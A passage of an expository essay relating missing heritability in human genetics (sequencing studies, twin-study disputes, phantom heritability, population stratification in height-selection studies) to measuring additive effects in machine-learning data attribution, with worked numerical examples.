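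The calculation starts with a relatedness score for every pair of people:

relatedness = average over all variants of (x₁ − 2p)(x₂ − 2p) / (2p(1 − p))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two people's allele counts and p is the allele's frequency, so 2p is the average count. For an allele with a frequency of 0.5, a pair scores +2 if both people have two copies and −2 if one has two copies and the other has none. Averaged over 294,831 variants, the score for a pair of strangers is very close to zero. Yang and colleagues kept only people whose relatedness to everyone else was below 0.025, roughly the level of distant cousins.

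The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If genetic effects are additive and environments are unrelated to relatedness, the covariance between two people's heights is their relatedness times the variance due to the measured variants. So, on average:

(difference in height)² = 2 × (total variance) − 2 × relatedness × (variance due to measured variants)

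This is a straight line whose intercept is twice the total variance and whose slope is minus twice the variance that the measured variants account for. Yang and colleagues found an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01, in standardised units. The total variance is therefore 0.99, of which the measured variants account for 0.505, or 51%. The signal in any one pair is tiny, since the expected squared difference is 1.96 at a relatedness of 0.02 and 2.00 at −0.02, but 3,925 people make 7.7 million pairs, which is enough to estimate the slope.

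Yang and colleagues used the line as a check on their main estimate, which came from a more accurate likelihood method and was 45%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The detected variants accounted for only 5%, so most of the effect of common variants was in the data but spread over variants too weak to pass the threshold.

The rest of the gap, from 45% to 80%, could come from variants that the array didn't cover. Yang and colleagues showed how large that loss could be by simulating traits with a true heritability of 0.8 and 2,000 causal variants, using real people's genotypes. The method estimated heritability at 0.82 when the causal variants were in the data and 0.68 when they were not. When the missing causal variants were also uncommon, the estimate was 0.43, because the common variants on the array are poor stand-ins for uncommon ones.

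### What sequencing recovered

Researchers then sequenced whole genomes so that the data would include rare variants too. Early attempts with about 25,000 people had standard errors of around 10 percentage points, too large for firm conclusions. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; published online in *Nature* in November 2025) used the genomes of 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It applied GREML to 40 million variants and 34 traits. The family estimates came from 171,446 pairs of relatives, also in UK Biobank.

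Across traits, the measured variants explained an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from families. Common variants, those with a frequency of at least 1%, accounted for 68 percentage points, and rarer variants for 20. The total share differed greatly between traits.

| Trait | Measured share | Family estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.709 | 0.882 | 0.80 |
| Body mass index | 0.339 | 0.392 | 0.86 |
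| White blood cell count | 0.324 | 0.319 | 1.02 |
| Number of children | 0.075 | 0.152 | 0.49 |
| Telomere length | 0.127 | 0.377 | 0.34 |

Two thirds of the heritability of telomere length (the length of the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes) is still missing. For nine traits, the measured share exceeded the family estimate. Variants can't explain more than all of the true heritability, so at least some of these ratios above 100% reflect sampling error, and the 88% average includes them. Wainschtein and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have overstated the contribution of rare variants, because they selected traits for which it was statistically detectable.

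Most of the heritability measured in sequenced data has not yet been traced to particular variants. The individual variants that Wainschtein and colleagues identified explained 31% of the common-variant heritability and 11% of the rare-variant heritability. Multiplying these averages through gives a rough breakdown of every 100 points of family-estimated heritability: researchers can attribute about 23 to particular variants, another 65 are somewhere in the sequenced data, and 12 are missing from it. Larger samples should let researchers trace more of the 65 to particular variants. For height, a GWAS of more than five million people has already identified variants that explain all the heritability measured for common variants.

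The missing 12 points have several possible sources. The main analysis left out variants carried by fewer than about one person in 5,000, and the sequencing method detects long structural changes poorly. The reference genome is also missing about 8% of the DNA. The family estimates may be too high, even though Wainschtein and colleagues tried to allow for interactions and for people choosing partners like themselves. When they added the ultra-rare variants in a separate analysis, most totals changed little. The measured heritability of number of children rose from 0.074 to 0.126, but the same analysis gave negative heritabilities for many traits, a sign that the statistical model doesn't fit such rare variants well.

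### The dispute over twin studies

The family-based heritability estimates in this study average about 0.33 across the 34 traits. Twin studies usually give much higher estimates, so sequencing could close most of the gap with the estimates from UK Biobank relatives and still leave a large gap with those from twins.

Sasha Gusev, a molecular geneticist, argues in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that the twin figures are wrong. His evidence is that three methods with different weaknesses all give an average heritability of about 30%, whereas twin studies of similar traits average 50 to 60%:

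- GREML with whole-genome sequences, as Wainschtein and colleagues used it on 34 traits.
- Sibling regression, which a team working with the company 23andMe applied to 14 traits. Full siblings share half their DNA on average, but chance makes the real figure vary, from 37% to 62% in one large sample. The method tests whether siblings who share more are also more alike.
- Relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR), which another team applied to 14 traits in Iceland. It compares pairs of people after accounting for how related their parents are, so that only the random part of inheritance is left.

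GREML is the weakest of these methods for testing the twin estimates, because it can count environmental differences as genetic when they correlate with ancestry. For education, controlling for birthplace noticeably lowers the GREML estimate. Sibling regression and RDR largely avoid this problem, so their agreement with each other is stronger evidence.

However, this agreement is between averages, and the three studies covered different sets of traits. Estimates for height, which many teams have studied, agree less closely. The table combines the results of Wainschtein and colleagues with figures that Young (2019) collected in *Solving the missing heritability problem*.

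| Method | Heritability of height | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Twins, several European countries | 0.73 to 0.81 | not given |
| UK Biobank relatives | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| GREML, whole-genome sequences | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Sibling regression | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| RDR, Iceland | 0.55 | 0.05 |

For height, twin estimates are only a little above the sequencing result, and the RDR estimate is well below it. Some of the spread may be real. Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist who broadly agrees with Gusev, points out in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that heritability belongs to a trait in a particular population. He warns that an average across traits can falsely suggest a fixed quantity. Gusev would prefer to compare all the methods on the same people and traits, but he had to take his twin figures from older studies of other groups.

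Twin studies could go wrong if genes interact with the family environment. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* quotes an example from Gusev in which a peanut allergy requires both a certain mutation and a childhood home without early exposure to nuts. Identical twins share the mutation and the home, so they always match. Fraternal twins share the home but only some of the genes, so their correlation is half as high. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a heritability of 100%, although the home matters as much as the mutation. Among unrelated people, the mutation predicts the allergy much less well because many carriers grew up with nuts.

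Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that much of the missing heritability is explained by genes having different effects in different homes. Adopted children grow up in different homes from their biological relatives, yet adoption studies give results similar to those of twin studies. If the effects of genes depended heavily on the home, polygenic scores should also predict better within families, where the home is the same, but they predict worse.

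Others defend the assumption that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins. Aporia's *A response to Sasha Gusev on IQ* argues that researchers have tested this assumption extensively and that, although it is not strictly true, the violations are too small to change the estimates much.

Another reply is that the new estimates are too low. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* reports this argument for intelligence, which UK Biobank measured with a short, noisy test. Random error in a test counts as non-genetic variation, which lowers the heritability estimate. Two defenders of the twin figures, Emil Kirkegaard and the blogger Cremieux, corrected for the noise and raised the estimate from about 33% to 55%, within the range they expected.

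The correction is reasonable for intelligence, but it can't explain the overall pattern. By Alexander's comparison, the family estimates in UK Biobank average only about 60% of typical twin estimates, and the shortfall is just as large for biomedical traits such as white blood cell count. Critics of twin studies also have trouble explaining those traits, because their explanations often involve social behaviour, such as the choice of a partner. Alexander concludes that neither side has won. Gusev's case that twin estimates are too high on average seems stronger, but nobody has shown convincingly what inflates them for a trait like white blood cell count.

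### Phantom heritability

Interactions between genes could also inflate estimates of heritability from family studies. In *The mystery of missing heritability*, Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012) showed that even if geneticists found every variant that affects a trait, half of its heritability could still appear to be missing. They called the illusory part "phantom heritability".

In their model, a trait depends on several biological inputs and is limited by the scarcest one. Each input is a sum of genetic and environmental effects, but taking the minimum of the inputs makes those effects interact. Identical twins inherit the same genes for every input, while fraternal twins may be alike on most inputs and still differ on the limiting one. The genetic part of fraternal twins' resemblance is therefore less than half that of identical twins, whereas an additive model predicts exactly half.

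Zuk and colleagues considered a case with four inputs, each with a heritability of 50%. The correlation is 0.624 for identical twins and 0.354 for fraternal twins, so the twin method gives a heritability of 2 × (0.624 − 0.354) = 0.54. The true narrow-sense heritability, the most that additive effects can explain, is 0.254. A perfect GWAS would therefore seem to explain only 47% of the heritability (0.254/0.54), even though there would be no more variants to find that could explain the other 53%.

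Such interactions are hard to detect directly. In a similar model of a disease, Zuk and colleagues considered two fairly common variants that each raise the risk by a factor of 1.3. A study would need about 4,900 people to have a 50% chance of detecting either variant, and about 450,000 to detect the interaction between them. With 100,000 people, geneticists would probably find all such variants, see almost no interactions, and wrongly conclude that the effects add up.

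For Crohn's disease, the 71 locations known at the time explained 21.5% of the heritability under the additive model. They would explain 57.5% under a model with three inputs, and the available data could not distinguish between the two models. Zuk and colleagues presented this as proof that the problem could occur. They did not claim that interactions explain most missing heritability, and they expected geneticists to find many more variants.

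GREML largely avoids this kind of inflation because people who are nearly unrelated seldom share whole combinations of variants. Sibling regression doesn't avoid it, so comparing its estimates with those from RDR helps test how much interactions matter. The two methods give nearly equal averages, which Gusev takes as evidence that interactions matter little overall, although the two studies mostly covered different traits. Body mass index may be an exception, since sibling regression gives 39 to 55%, while RDR and GREML give 29 to 34%. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* (2024) found signs of interactions in all 25 UK Biobank traits it examined. Interactions can therefore be widespread yet explain only a small part of the gap between twin and molecular estimates.

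### Three places to look for a gap

Known causes may explain less than expected for three reasons. The other causes may be in the data but too weak to identify one by one, in which case a larger sample is needed. They may be missing from the data, in which case researchers need to record more. Or the expected total may be too high, in which case neither a larger sample nor more recording can make up the difference.

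The measured share can reveal a detection problem before anyone has found the individual causes. It can't distinguish unrecorded causes from an inflated benchmark, because either would leave the measured share short of the total. Telling them apart requires a second benchmark that doesn't depend on the same assumptions, so geneticists turned to sibling regression and RDR.

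## How much of a behaviour do single-example effects add up to?

Attribution methods give each training example a score, so at best they can account for the additive part of a behaviour, meaning the part that single-example effects add up to. Geneticists have struggled to measure the equivalent part of a trait, but a researcher with a small model can train more models. Saunshi and colleagues worked out how to measure the additive part of a behaviour from those extra models, and their formula closely matches one that geneticists have applied to families since 1954.

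### Single effects, pairs and higher terms

Suppose each example enters the training set independently with probability p. Averaging the behaviour measure over many runs on the same training set removes training randomness, so the average depends only on which examples the set includes. Saunshi and colleagues write this average as a sum of a constant, a term for every example, a term for every pair, a term for every trio and so on. They define the terms to be uncorrelated across random training sets, so the variances of the terms add up to the total variance.

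For example, a training set might include either, both or neither of two near-identical husky photos, A and B, with p = ½. The margin on a third husky photo is 1 if the model trained on neither A nor B, and 3 if it trained on one or both. Adding A raises the margin by 2 when B is absent and doesn't change it when B is present, so A's average effect is 1. By symmetry, B's average effect is also 1.

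| Training set contains | Real margin | Best additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| A only | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| B only | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Both | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The margin has a variance of 0.75. The single-example terms account for 0.50 of it and the pair term for 0.25, so two thirds of the variance is additive even though the photos are perfect substitutes.

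The single-example terms are the average leave-one-out effects, which are also the weights of the best linear datamodel, apart from a known scaling. Saunshi and colleagues prove that this datamodel's squared error equals the variance of the terms for pairs and larger groups of examples. Training more models makes the weights more precise but can't reduce this error. The LASSO penalty also distorts the weights by shrinking them all towards zero.

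### Training runs as relatives

Measuring that error by fitting a datamodel can require more trained models as the training set grows. Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate it by comparing pairs of related training sets, using a number of models that doesn't grow with the size of the training set.

They draw one training set at random and then build a second from it, one example at a time. With probability r they copy the first set's decision to include or exclude the example, and otherwise they make a new random decision. The two sets are identical at r = 1 and independent at r = 0, although when p = ½ independent sets still share about half their examples by chance. They train on both sets, multiply the two behaviour measures and average the product over many pairs. This average is called the noise stability, h(r).

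Most terms cancel in that average because they are uncorrelated. The term for a single example contributes its full variance if the decision about that example was a copy and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes r times its variance. The term for a pair contributes only if both decisions were copies, which has probability r². Therefore:

h(r) = B0 + B1 r + B2 r² + B3 r³ + …

B0 is the square of the average behaviour measure, B1 is the variance due to single examples, B2 is the variance due to pairs, and so on.

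The genetic formula, as Walsh, Visscher and Lynch (2021), in *Resemblance Between Relatives*, present it, gives the genetic covariance between two relatives:

covariance = r V(A) + r² V(AA) + r³ V(AAA) + … + dominance terms

Here r is the expected share of their DNA that the relatives inherited from the same ancestors. V(A) is the additive variance, and V(AA) is the variance from interactions between pairs of variants. Cockerham and his professor, Kempthorne, each published the general result independently in 1954.

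| Relatives | Weight on V(A) | Weight on V(AA) | Equivalent training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | 1 | 1 | Same subset, different random seeds |
| Parent and child | 1/2 | 1/4 | Subsets with r = 1/2 |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 1/16 | Subsets with r = 1/4 |
| First cousins | 1/8 | 1/64 | Subsets with r = 1/8 |
| Unrelated people | 0 | 0 | Independent subsets |

The dominance terms cover interactions between a person's two copies of the same stretch of DNA. They have no counterpart here because an example is either in the training set or out of it. The other difference is that a covariance leaves out the mean, whereas h(r) includes it as B0.

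Both formulas have this shape because both rely on uncorrelated terms. The 2006 paper *Models and partition of variance for quantitative trait loci with epistasis* describes how Cockerham separated the kinds of genetic effect with orthogonal contrasts, which serve the same purpose. Saunshi and colleagues took their formula from the mathematics of Boolean functions and cite no work in genetics.

The genetic formula assumes conditions that real families often violate. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, a 2010 paper, lists random mating, no selection and no correlation between variants, and notes that tightly linked variants take many generations to become uncorrelated. A researcher who draws training subsets at random and picks the random seeds separately satisfies the equivalent assumptions by design, so the formula is better justified for training runs than for people.

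### A worked example

Suppose that the average product of two margins is 4.00 for independent subsets, 4.35 for subsets with r = 0.5 and 4.80 for identical subsets, and that there are no terms beyond pairs. These invented figures give B0 = 4.00 and two equations:

0.5 B1 + 0.25 B2 = 0.35

B1 + B2 = 0.80

The solution is B1 = 0.6 and B2 = 0.2, so interactions make up 0.2/0.8, or 25%, of the variance due to the choice of training data.

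A researcher who ignored interactions and drew a straight line through the first two values would estimate B1 at 0.7, because they would count half of the pair variance as additive. Gal, Sankararaman and Rosset (2026) show in *Bias in Method-of-Moments Heritability Estimation Under Model Misspecification* that, for a common family of heritability estimates, variance from a source the fitted model omits moves into the components it includes.

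Saunshi and colleagues tested their method on networks each trained on about half of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each of three values of r, they trained 12,000 models, ten on each subset in 600 pairs. The "normalised residual" was below 0.1 for almost half of the 1,000 test images, which they take as evidence that a good linear fit exists.

The normalised residual divides the variance from interactions by h(1), which includes B0, so it can fall below 0.1 mainly because an image's average margin is far from zero. In the worked example, it is 0.2/4.80, or 4%, although interactions account for 25% of the variance that the data cause. Residuals below 0.1 for those images therefore don't show that interactions account for less than a tenth of the data-driven variance.

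If the average margin in the example is 0.5 instead of 2 and everything else stays the same, B0 falls from 4.00 to 0.25 and the normalised residual rises from 4% to 19%, although the training examples combine exactly as before. Saunshi and colleagues found that linear fits were worst for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero, and suggested exploring why. This arithmetic probably explains at least part of their finding. The individual estimates are also somewhat noisy, since repeating the calculation with different values of r gave a rank correlation of about 0.8.

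### Adding training randomness

So far the example has left out differences between runs on the same data. Suppose these have a variance of 0.8. The margin of a single trained model then has a variance of 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.6:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Single-example effects | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Interactions | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| Training randomness | 0.8 | 50% |

The 37.5% is the counterpart of narrow-sense heritability, and it limits how well any set of single-example scores can predict one model.

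Applying the twin method to these models would give a different answer. Two runs on the same subset have a correlation of 0.8/1.6 = 0.50, and runs on subsets with r = 0.5 have a correlation of 0.35/1.6 = 0.22. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 56%, which is more than the whole contribution of the data, additive or not. This is the "phantom heritability" that Zuk and colleagues described, and it is directly visible here because the true shares are known.

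Training randomness can also look like interaction. To estimate h(1), a researcher should multiply the margins of two runs that used the same subset but different seeds. Squaring one run's margin instead would add the full 0.8 and turn 4.80 into 5.60. The equations would then give B1 = −0.2 and B2 = 1.8, but a variance can't be negative. Saunshi and colleagues averaged ten runs per subset, but squaring such an average would still leave a tenth of the noise, enough to raise the estimate of B2 in the example from 0.20 to 0.36.

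Gal and colleagues show that the standard heritability calculation avoids this problem because, in effect, it uses only products of different people's traits. More complicated models can still have the problem. For example, a model that ignores differences in noise between environments overestimates the interaction between genes and environment, even when there is none.

### Three reasons for a low score

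The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests an attribution method by ranking retrained models according to their summed scores. A low LDS doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are bad, because interactions and training randomness lower it too. If ordinary correlation is a fair stand-in for rank correlation, the three causes multiply:

LDS ≈ accuracy of the scores × √(additive share of data-driven variance) × √(data-driven share of total variance)

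Accuracy here means the correlation between the method's sums and the sums of the true average effects. The formula works because a sum of single-example scores is uncorrelated with interactions and with training randomness. It is exact only when each example is included in the subset independently, whereas LDS tests normally fix the subset size.

In the worked example, the last two factors are √0.75 = 0.87 and √0.5 = 0.71, so even perfect scores would get an LDS of only 0.61 when the test uses one run per subset. A method with an LDS of 0.40 would have an accuracy of 0.40/0.61, or about 0.65.

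| Cause of the loss | Factor | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 0.65 | A better method, or more models to fit it on |
| Interactions | 0.87 | Scores for pairs or groups, or a different behaviour measure |
| Training randomness | 0.71 | More runs on each test subset |

Averaging five runs per test subset would cut the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.16 and raise the method's LDS from 0.40 to 0.52, without any change to its attribution scores. LDS figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers averaged over the same number of runs.

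A researcher can separate the causes by training a few hundred extra models. Comparing pairs of runs on identical subsets shows how much of the variation in behaviour comes from the data, and comparing pairs on partly related subsets shows how much of that share is additive. What remains is estimation error. Geneticists make a similar comparison between the accuracy of a polygenic score and the heritability that the measured variants could explain. But an average LDS over many queries can hide large differences between them, because each query has its own ceiling.

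### Removing many examples at once

Interactions matter more when someone removes a chosen group of examples. Researchers fit a datamodel to random subsets, which almost never omit the whole group. With p at ½, the chance that a subset omits 20 particular examples is about one in a million. A datamodel could therefore be badly wrong about the effect of removing them together and still have a very small average error.

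Saunshi and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold. Suppose a model classifies a query correctly only if it trained on at least five of nine related photos, and each photo enters the training set with probability 0.9. Deleting one photo changes the result only if it was in the set along with exactly four of the other eight, which happens about 0.4% of the time. The single effects of five photos add up to about 2 percentage points of accuracy, but deleting all five leaves at most four, so accuracy falls from 99.9% to zero. They show that the gap between group and single effects can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

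The gap depends on how the behaviour is measured. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, but margins can keep growing. In a smoother version of the example, each related photo adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer (the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong).

| Related photos in the training set | Log-odds | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
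| 9 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 8 | 7 | 99.91% |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% |

Removing one photo lowers the probability by 0.08 percentage points, and removing five lowers it by 73, far more than five times as much. On the log-odds scale, the drops are 2 and exactly 10. Ilyas and colleagues used a margin that is closely related to log-odds, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this choice may help explain why deleting larger groups had a roughly proportional effect in their experiments. The example can't confirm this because it assumes that log-odds effects add.

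### When influence functions add up

Influence functions predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the examples' individual influences. This additivity is built into the method, so it isn't evidence that the real effects add up. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared the sums with the results of retraining logistic regressions on five datasets.

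"On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects" tested 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the task hard, it included many groups whose members were alike, such as clusters of similar examples or examples with a large influence on the same query. Rank correlations between predicted and real effects were still between 0.89 and 0.99. The predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a lot.

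The ranking was good enough to be useful. Koh and colleagues studied a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, and estimated the influence of each worker's examples as a group. The rank correlation between predicted and real effects was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. They also found that the number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence on the model's performance.

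But they also proved that neither the good ranking nor the underestimation is guaranteed. On artificial data, they found groups for which the influence had the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate. They left open why real datasets behave so much better than the theory guarantees.

The earlier regression on the pairs (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 5) shows where the underestimation comes from. If we remove both (1, 3) and (2, 5), their influences predict changes of −0.30 and −0.60 in the prediction at x = 3, or −0.90 in total. Refitting on the two remaining pairs gives θ = 7/5, which lowers the prediction from 6 to 4.2, an actual change of −1.80.

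| Method | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Sum of influences | −0.90 |
| Sum of influences, each corrected for its own leverage | −1.33 |
| Sum of influences, corrected for the pair's joint leverage | −1.80 |
| Refitting | −1.80 |

As with single removals, the error comes from leverage. The two examples have leverages of 0.1 and 0.4, which sum to 0.5, so removing both takes away half of the resistance to change, and the true effect is −0.90/(1 − 0.5) = −1.80.

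A Newton step makes the joint correction by recalculating the curvature with the whole group removed. It is very accurate for logistic regression, but each new group needs its own calculation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose the compromise in the table's second row, which is to correct each example for its own leverage and then add up the results. This takes little more computation than ordinary influence functions. The method is still additive, so it misses the part of the correction that depends on which examples are removed together.

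They tested it on logistic regressions for images, text and sound, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the real effects than the ordinary estimates were, especially when the model had many parameters relative to its training examples. For random data, their theory predicts good accuracy if the number of removed examples is well below n/√d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of parameters. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 parameters, that means removing well below 200 examples.

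This largely answers the question that Koh and colleagues left open. Every correction factor is greater than one, so ordinary influence underestimates the real effect. If the factors are also similar across examples, ordinary influence is roughly a constant fraction of the real effect and ranks groups correctly. The ranking can fail when the factors differ. In a task of classifying cats and dogs, groups chosen in different ways had such different factors that a group with a larger predicted effect sometimes had a smaller real one. The rescaled estimates still ranked the groups well.

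The evidence in both papers comes only from logistic regression, which avoids most of the difficulties influence functions have with neural networks. Koh and colleagues explicitly leave neural networks as an open question.

### Are human traits additive?

In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) conclude that additive variance typically makes up more than half of all genetic variance, and often nearly all of it, even though biochemical pathways are full of interactions between genes.

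Part of the evidence for the additive model comes from 86 traits in Australian twins. If genetic effects are additive and twins' shared environment doesn't matter, the correlation between identical twins should be exactly twice that between fraternal twins. The average correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. *Open problems in human trait genetics* also cites a 2015 meta-analysis of virtually all twin studies published from 1958 to 2012 as strong support for the model, but warns that researchers often take the model for granted.

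However, twin correlations can hide interactions, because a shared home can cancel their effect. Interactions tend to make identical twins more than twice as alike as fraternal twins, while a shared home tends to make them less than twice as alike. Hill and colleagues think the two are unlikely to cancel so neatly across many traits. Training runs with separately chosen seeds have nothing like a shared home, so they avoid this ambiguity. In the worked example, the correlation for identical subsets exceeds twice the correlation for half-related ones by about 0.06, half of the 12.5% share due to interactions.

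The evidence for additive variance is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that genes act additively. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (2016) points out that interacting genes can also produce mostly additive variance. Hill and colleagues agree about the mathematics and use it to explain their data. In their example of two genes whose effects depend entirely on each other, none of the variance is additive when both alleles at each gene are equally common, but about 90% is additive under a standard model in which most variants are rare. If nearly everyone has the same version of the second gene, the first has nearly the same effect in everyone, so a regression estimates it as a single effect. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* gives the general formula, in which a variant's average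 effect includes its interactions, weighted by how common the other variants are.

In data attribution, the researcher chooses the frequency. The table shows the two interchangeable husky photos from earlier and a pair with the opposite interaction, where the behaviour changes only if the model trained on exactly one of the two.

| Chance that each example is included | Average effect of one husky photo | Additive share, interchangeable pair | Additive share, "exactly one" pair |
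|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 95% | 78% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 67% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 18% | 78% |

Random halves of the training data are thus a harder test of additivity than human populations, where most variants are rare, so a good linear fit on these halves is better evidence that interactions are weak. This holds only if the calculation excludes the constant.

However, a datamodel fitted on random halves of the training data may not describe the model that people use, which trained on all of it. Saunshi and colleagues accept that a function could behave very differently at 50% and 60%, though they doubt that a trained network changes much when its training set grows by a fifth. The interchangeable photos show how the change could build up between 50% and 100%. A datamodel fitted on random halves gives each photo an effect of 1.0, but removing either photo alone from the full training set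 has no effect.

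## When does shared ancestry create a false association?

Population stratification can make a variant appear associated with a trait it doesn't affect, whereas interactions and training randomness make real effects harder to estimate. Stratification arises when groups of people differ both in how common the variant is and in living conditions that affect the trait. A larger sample makes the false association look more certain.

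### Chopsticks in numbers

*Why structure matters* (Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg, 2019) uses the classic example of skill with chopsticks, taken from Lander and Schork (1994). Most of the worldwide variation in this skill is cultural, but a worldwide GWAS would still find many associated variants, mostly ones that happen to differ in frequency between East Asia and the rest of the world.

Suppose a study recruits 1,000 people in East Asia, where 90% are skilled, and 1,000 in Europe, where 10% are. An allele with no effect on anything has a frequency of 0.8 in the East Asian group and 0.2 in the European group. If people inherit their two copies independently, these invented figures give the following counts:

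| Copies of the allele | East Asian group | European group | Skilled share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 of 40 skilled | 64 of 640 skilled | 15% |
| 1 | 288 of 320 skilled | 32 of 320 skilled | 50% |
| 2 | 576 of 640 skilled | 4 of 40 skilled | 85% |

Within each group, the number of copies makes no difference to the chance of being skilled. But a regression on all 2,000 people estimates that each copy raises that chance by 35 percentage points.

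The error requires both differences. For two groups of equal size, the false covariance between allele count and trait is:

½ × (difference in allele frequency) × (difference in average trait)

Here that is ½ × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. It would be zero if the allele were equally common in both groups, or if both groups were equally skilled.

Much smaller differences in frequency can also create a false association if the study is large enough. If the frequencies were 0.505 and 0.495, the estimated effect would be 0.8 percentage points per copy. The usual test statistic is roughly the sample size times the squared correlation, and it must reach about 30 for a variant to pass the GWAS threshold. For this variant, it would be about 0.3 in a study of 2,000 people and 32 in a study of 250,000.

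Polygenic scores compound the error because they add up the estimated effects of many variants. Random errors in those estimates tend to cancel, but errors from stratification accumulate. An allele that is slightly more common in the East Asian group gets a positive estimated effect and a slightly rarer allele gets a negative one, so both raise that group's average score. With 1,000 variants like the last one, the score would predict a gap of 16 percentage points between the groups, although none of the variants affects the trait.

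### Natural selection for height

Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. Starting in 2012, a series of papers reported that height-increasing alleles are also more common in the north, by more than random drift could explain, and concluded that natural selection was responsible. Most of these papers took their effect sizes from GIANT, a consortium that had pooled 79 height studies with 253,288 people.

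Two teams then repeated the analyses with effect sizes from about 337,000 UK Biobank participants of British ancestry. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, found that the north-south gradient in polygenic scores disappeared. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, found that other signs of selection shrank too:

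| Sign of selection | GIANT | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between an allele's recent spread and the strength of its association with height | 0.078 | Within 0.01 of zero |
| Differences between 19 European populations, using many weakly associated variants | 1,100 | 64 |
| The same, using only variants that pass the GWAS threshold | 48 | 33 |

Random drift alone would give a value of about 18 in the last two rows. When Sohail and colleagues used effect sizes from UK Biobank siblings, the excess differences disappeared.

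The GIANT estimates were mostly good. Berg and colleagues found that the effect sizes from the two sources agreed closely for 1,652 variants, with a squared correlation of 0.78. But alleles that are more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have more positive effects in GIANT, and this frequency difference accounted for about 6% of the variation in the remaining disagreement. A bias that small rarely matters when geneticists look for individual variants, but summed over thousands of variants, it was enough to create a false signal of natural selection.

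The measure of recent spread had a related weakness. It uses the distance to the nearest very rare variants to estimate whether an allele has become more common in roughly the last 2,000 years. Sohail and colleagues point out that northern Europeans have less genetic diversity, so alleles common in the north tend to have fewer rare variants nearby and look as if they spread recently. The spread measure and the GIANT effect sizes therefore correlated because both tracked north-south differences in allele frequency.

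Earlier researchers had tried to rule out stratification by checking their results against a study of about 17,500 sibling pairs. That check should have worked, and it seemed to confirm the selection signal very strongly. However, a computational error had left the released sibling estimates badly stratified. Berg and colleagues found no consistent signal in the corrected version, released in November 2018.

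Some selection on height may still be real. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) repeated the correlation test with a larger set of siblings. The correlation was 0.022 using ordinary estimates and 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020) using sibling-based ones. The sibling-based result is evidence for selection, but the signal is far weaker than the 0.078 from GIANT.

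### Corrections and what they leave behind

Genomic control divides every test statistic by the same number, so it can't change their ranking. The divisor is the observed median statistic over 0.455, which is roughly the median expected if there were no confounding and almost no variant affected the trait. If the observed median is three times the expected one, the statistic for the first chopsticks allele falls from about 678 to 226, which still easily passes the significance threshold. Genomic control corrects too little for variants with unusually large frequency differences and too much for the rest. In a highly polygenic trait, real effects also raise the median, so the correction removes some true signal.

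Principal components correct each variant's estimated effect separately. The researcher computes the main directions in which the participants' genomes vary, which often follow geography, and adds each person's position along them to the regression. In the chopsticks study, the leading component would separate the two groups, and the allele's estimated effect would fall to about zero.

But small studies can't measure these components well, and each of GIANT's 79 studies made its own correction. Sohail and colleagues suggest that this left some stratification uncorrected. Using a more uniform sample may reduce stratification more than improving the correction would. When Berg and colleagues left the components out of their analysis of British participants, the selection signal still didn't appear.

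A mixed model uses the relatedness of every pair of participants, much as GREML does. It assumes that genetically similar people have similar traits, and attributes to a variant only what this similarity doesn't explain. This adjusts for both close relatives and broad ancestry, but it adjusts for environmental differences only to the extent that they correlate with relatedness. Berg and colleagues examined a mixed-model analysis of 459,000 UK Biobank participants of any European ancestry. The correlation with recent spread was 0.018, twice that in the British-only sample, and they suspect that some stratification remained.

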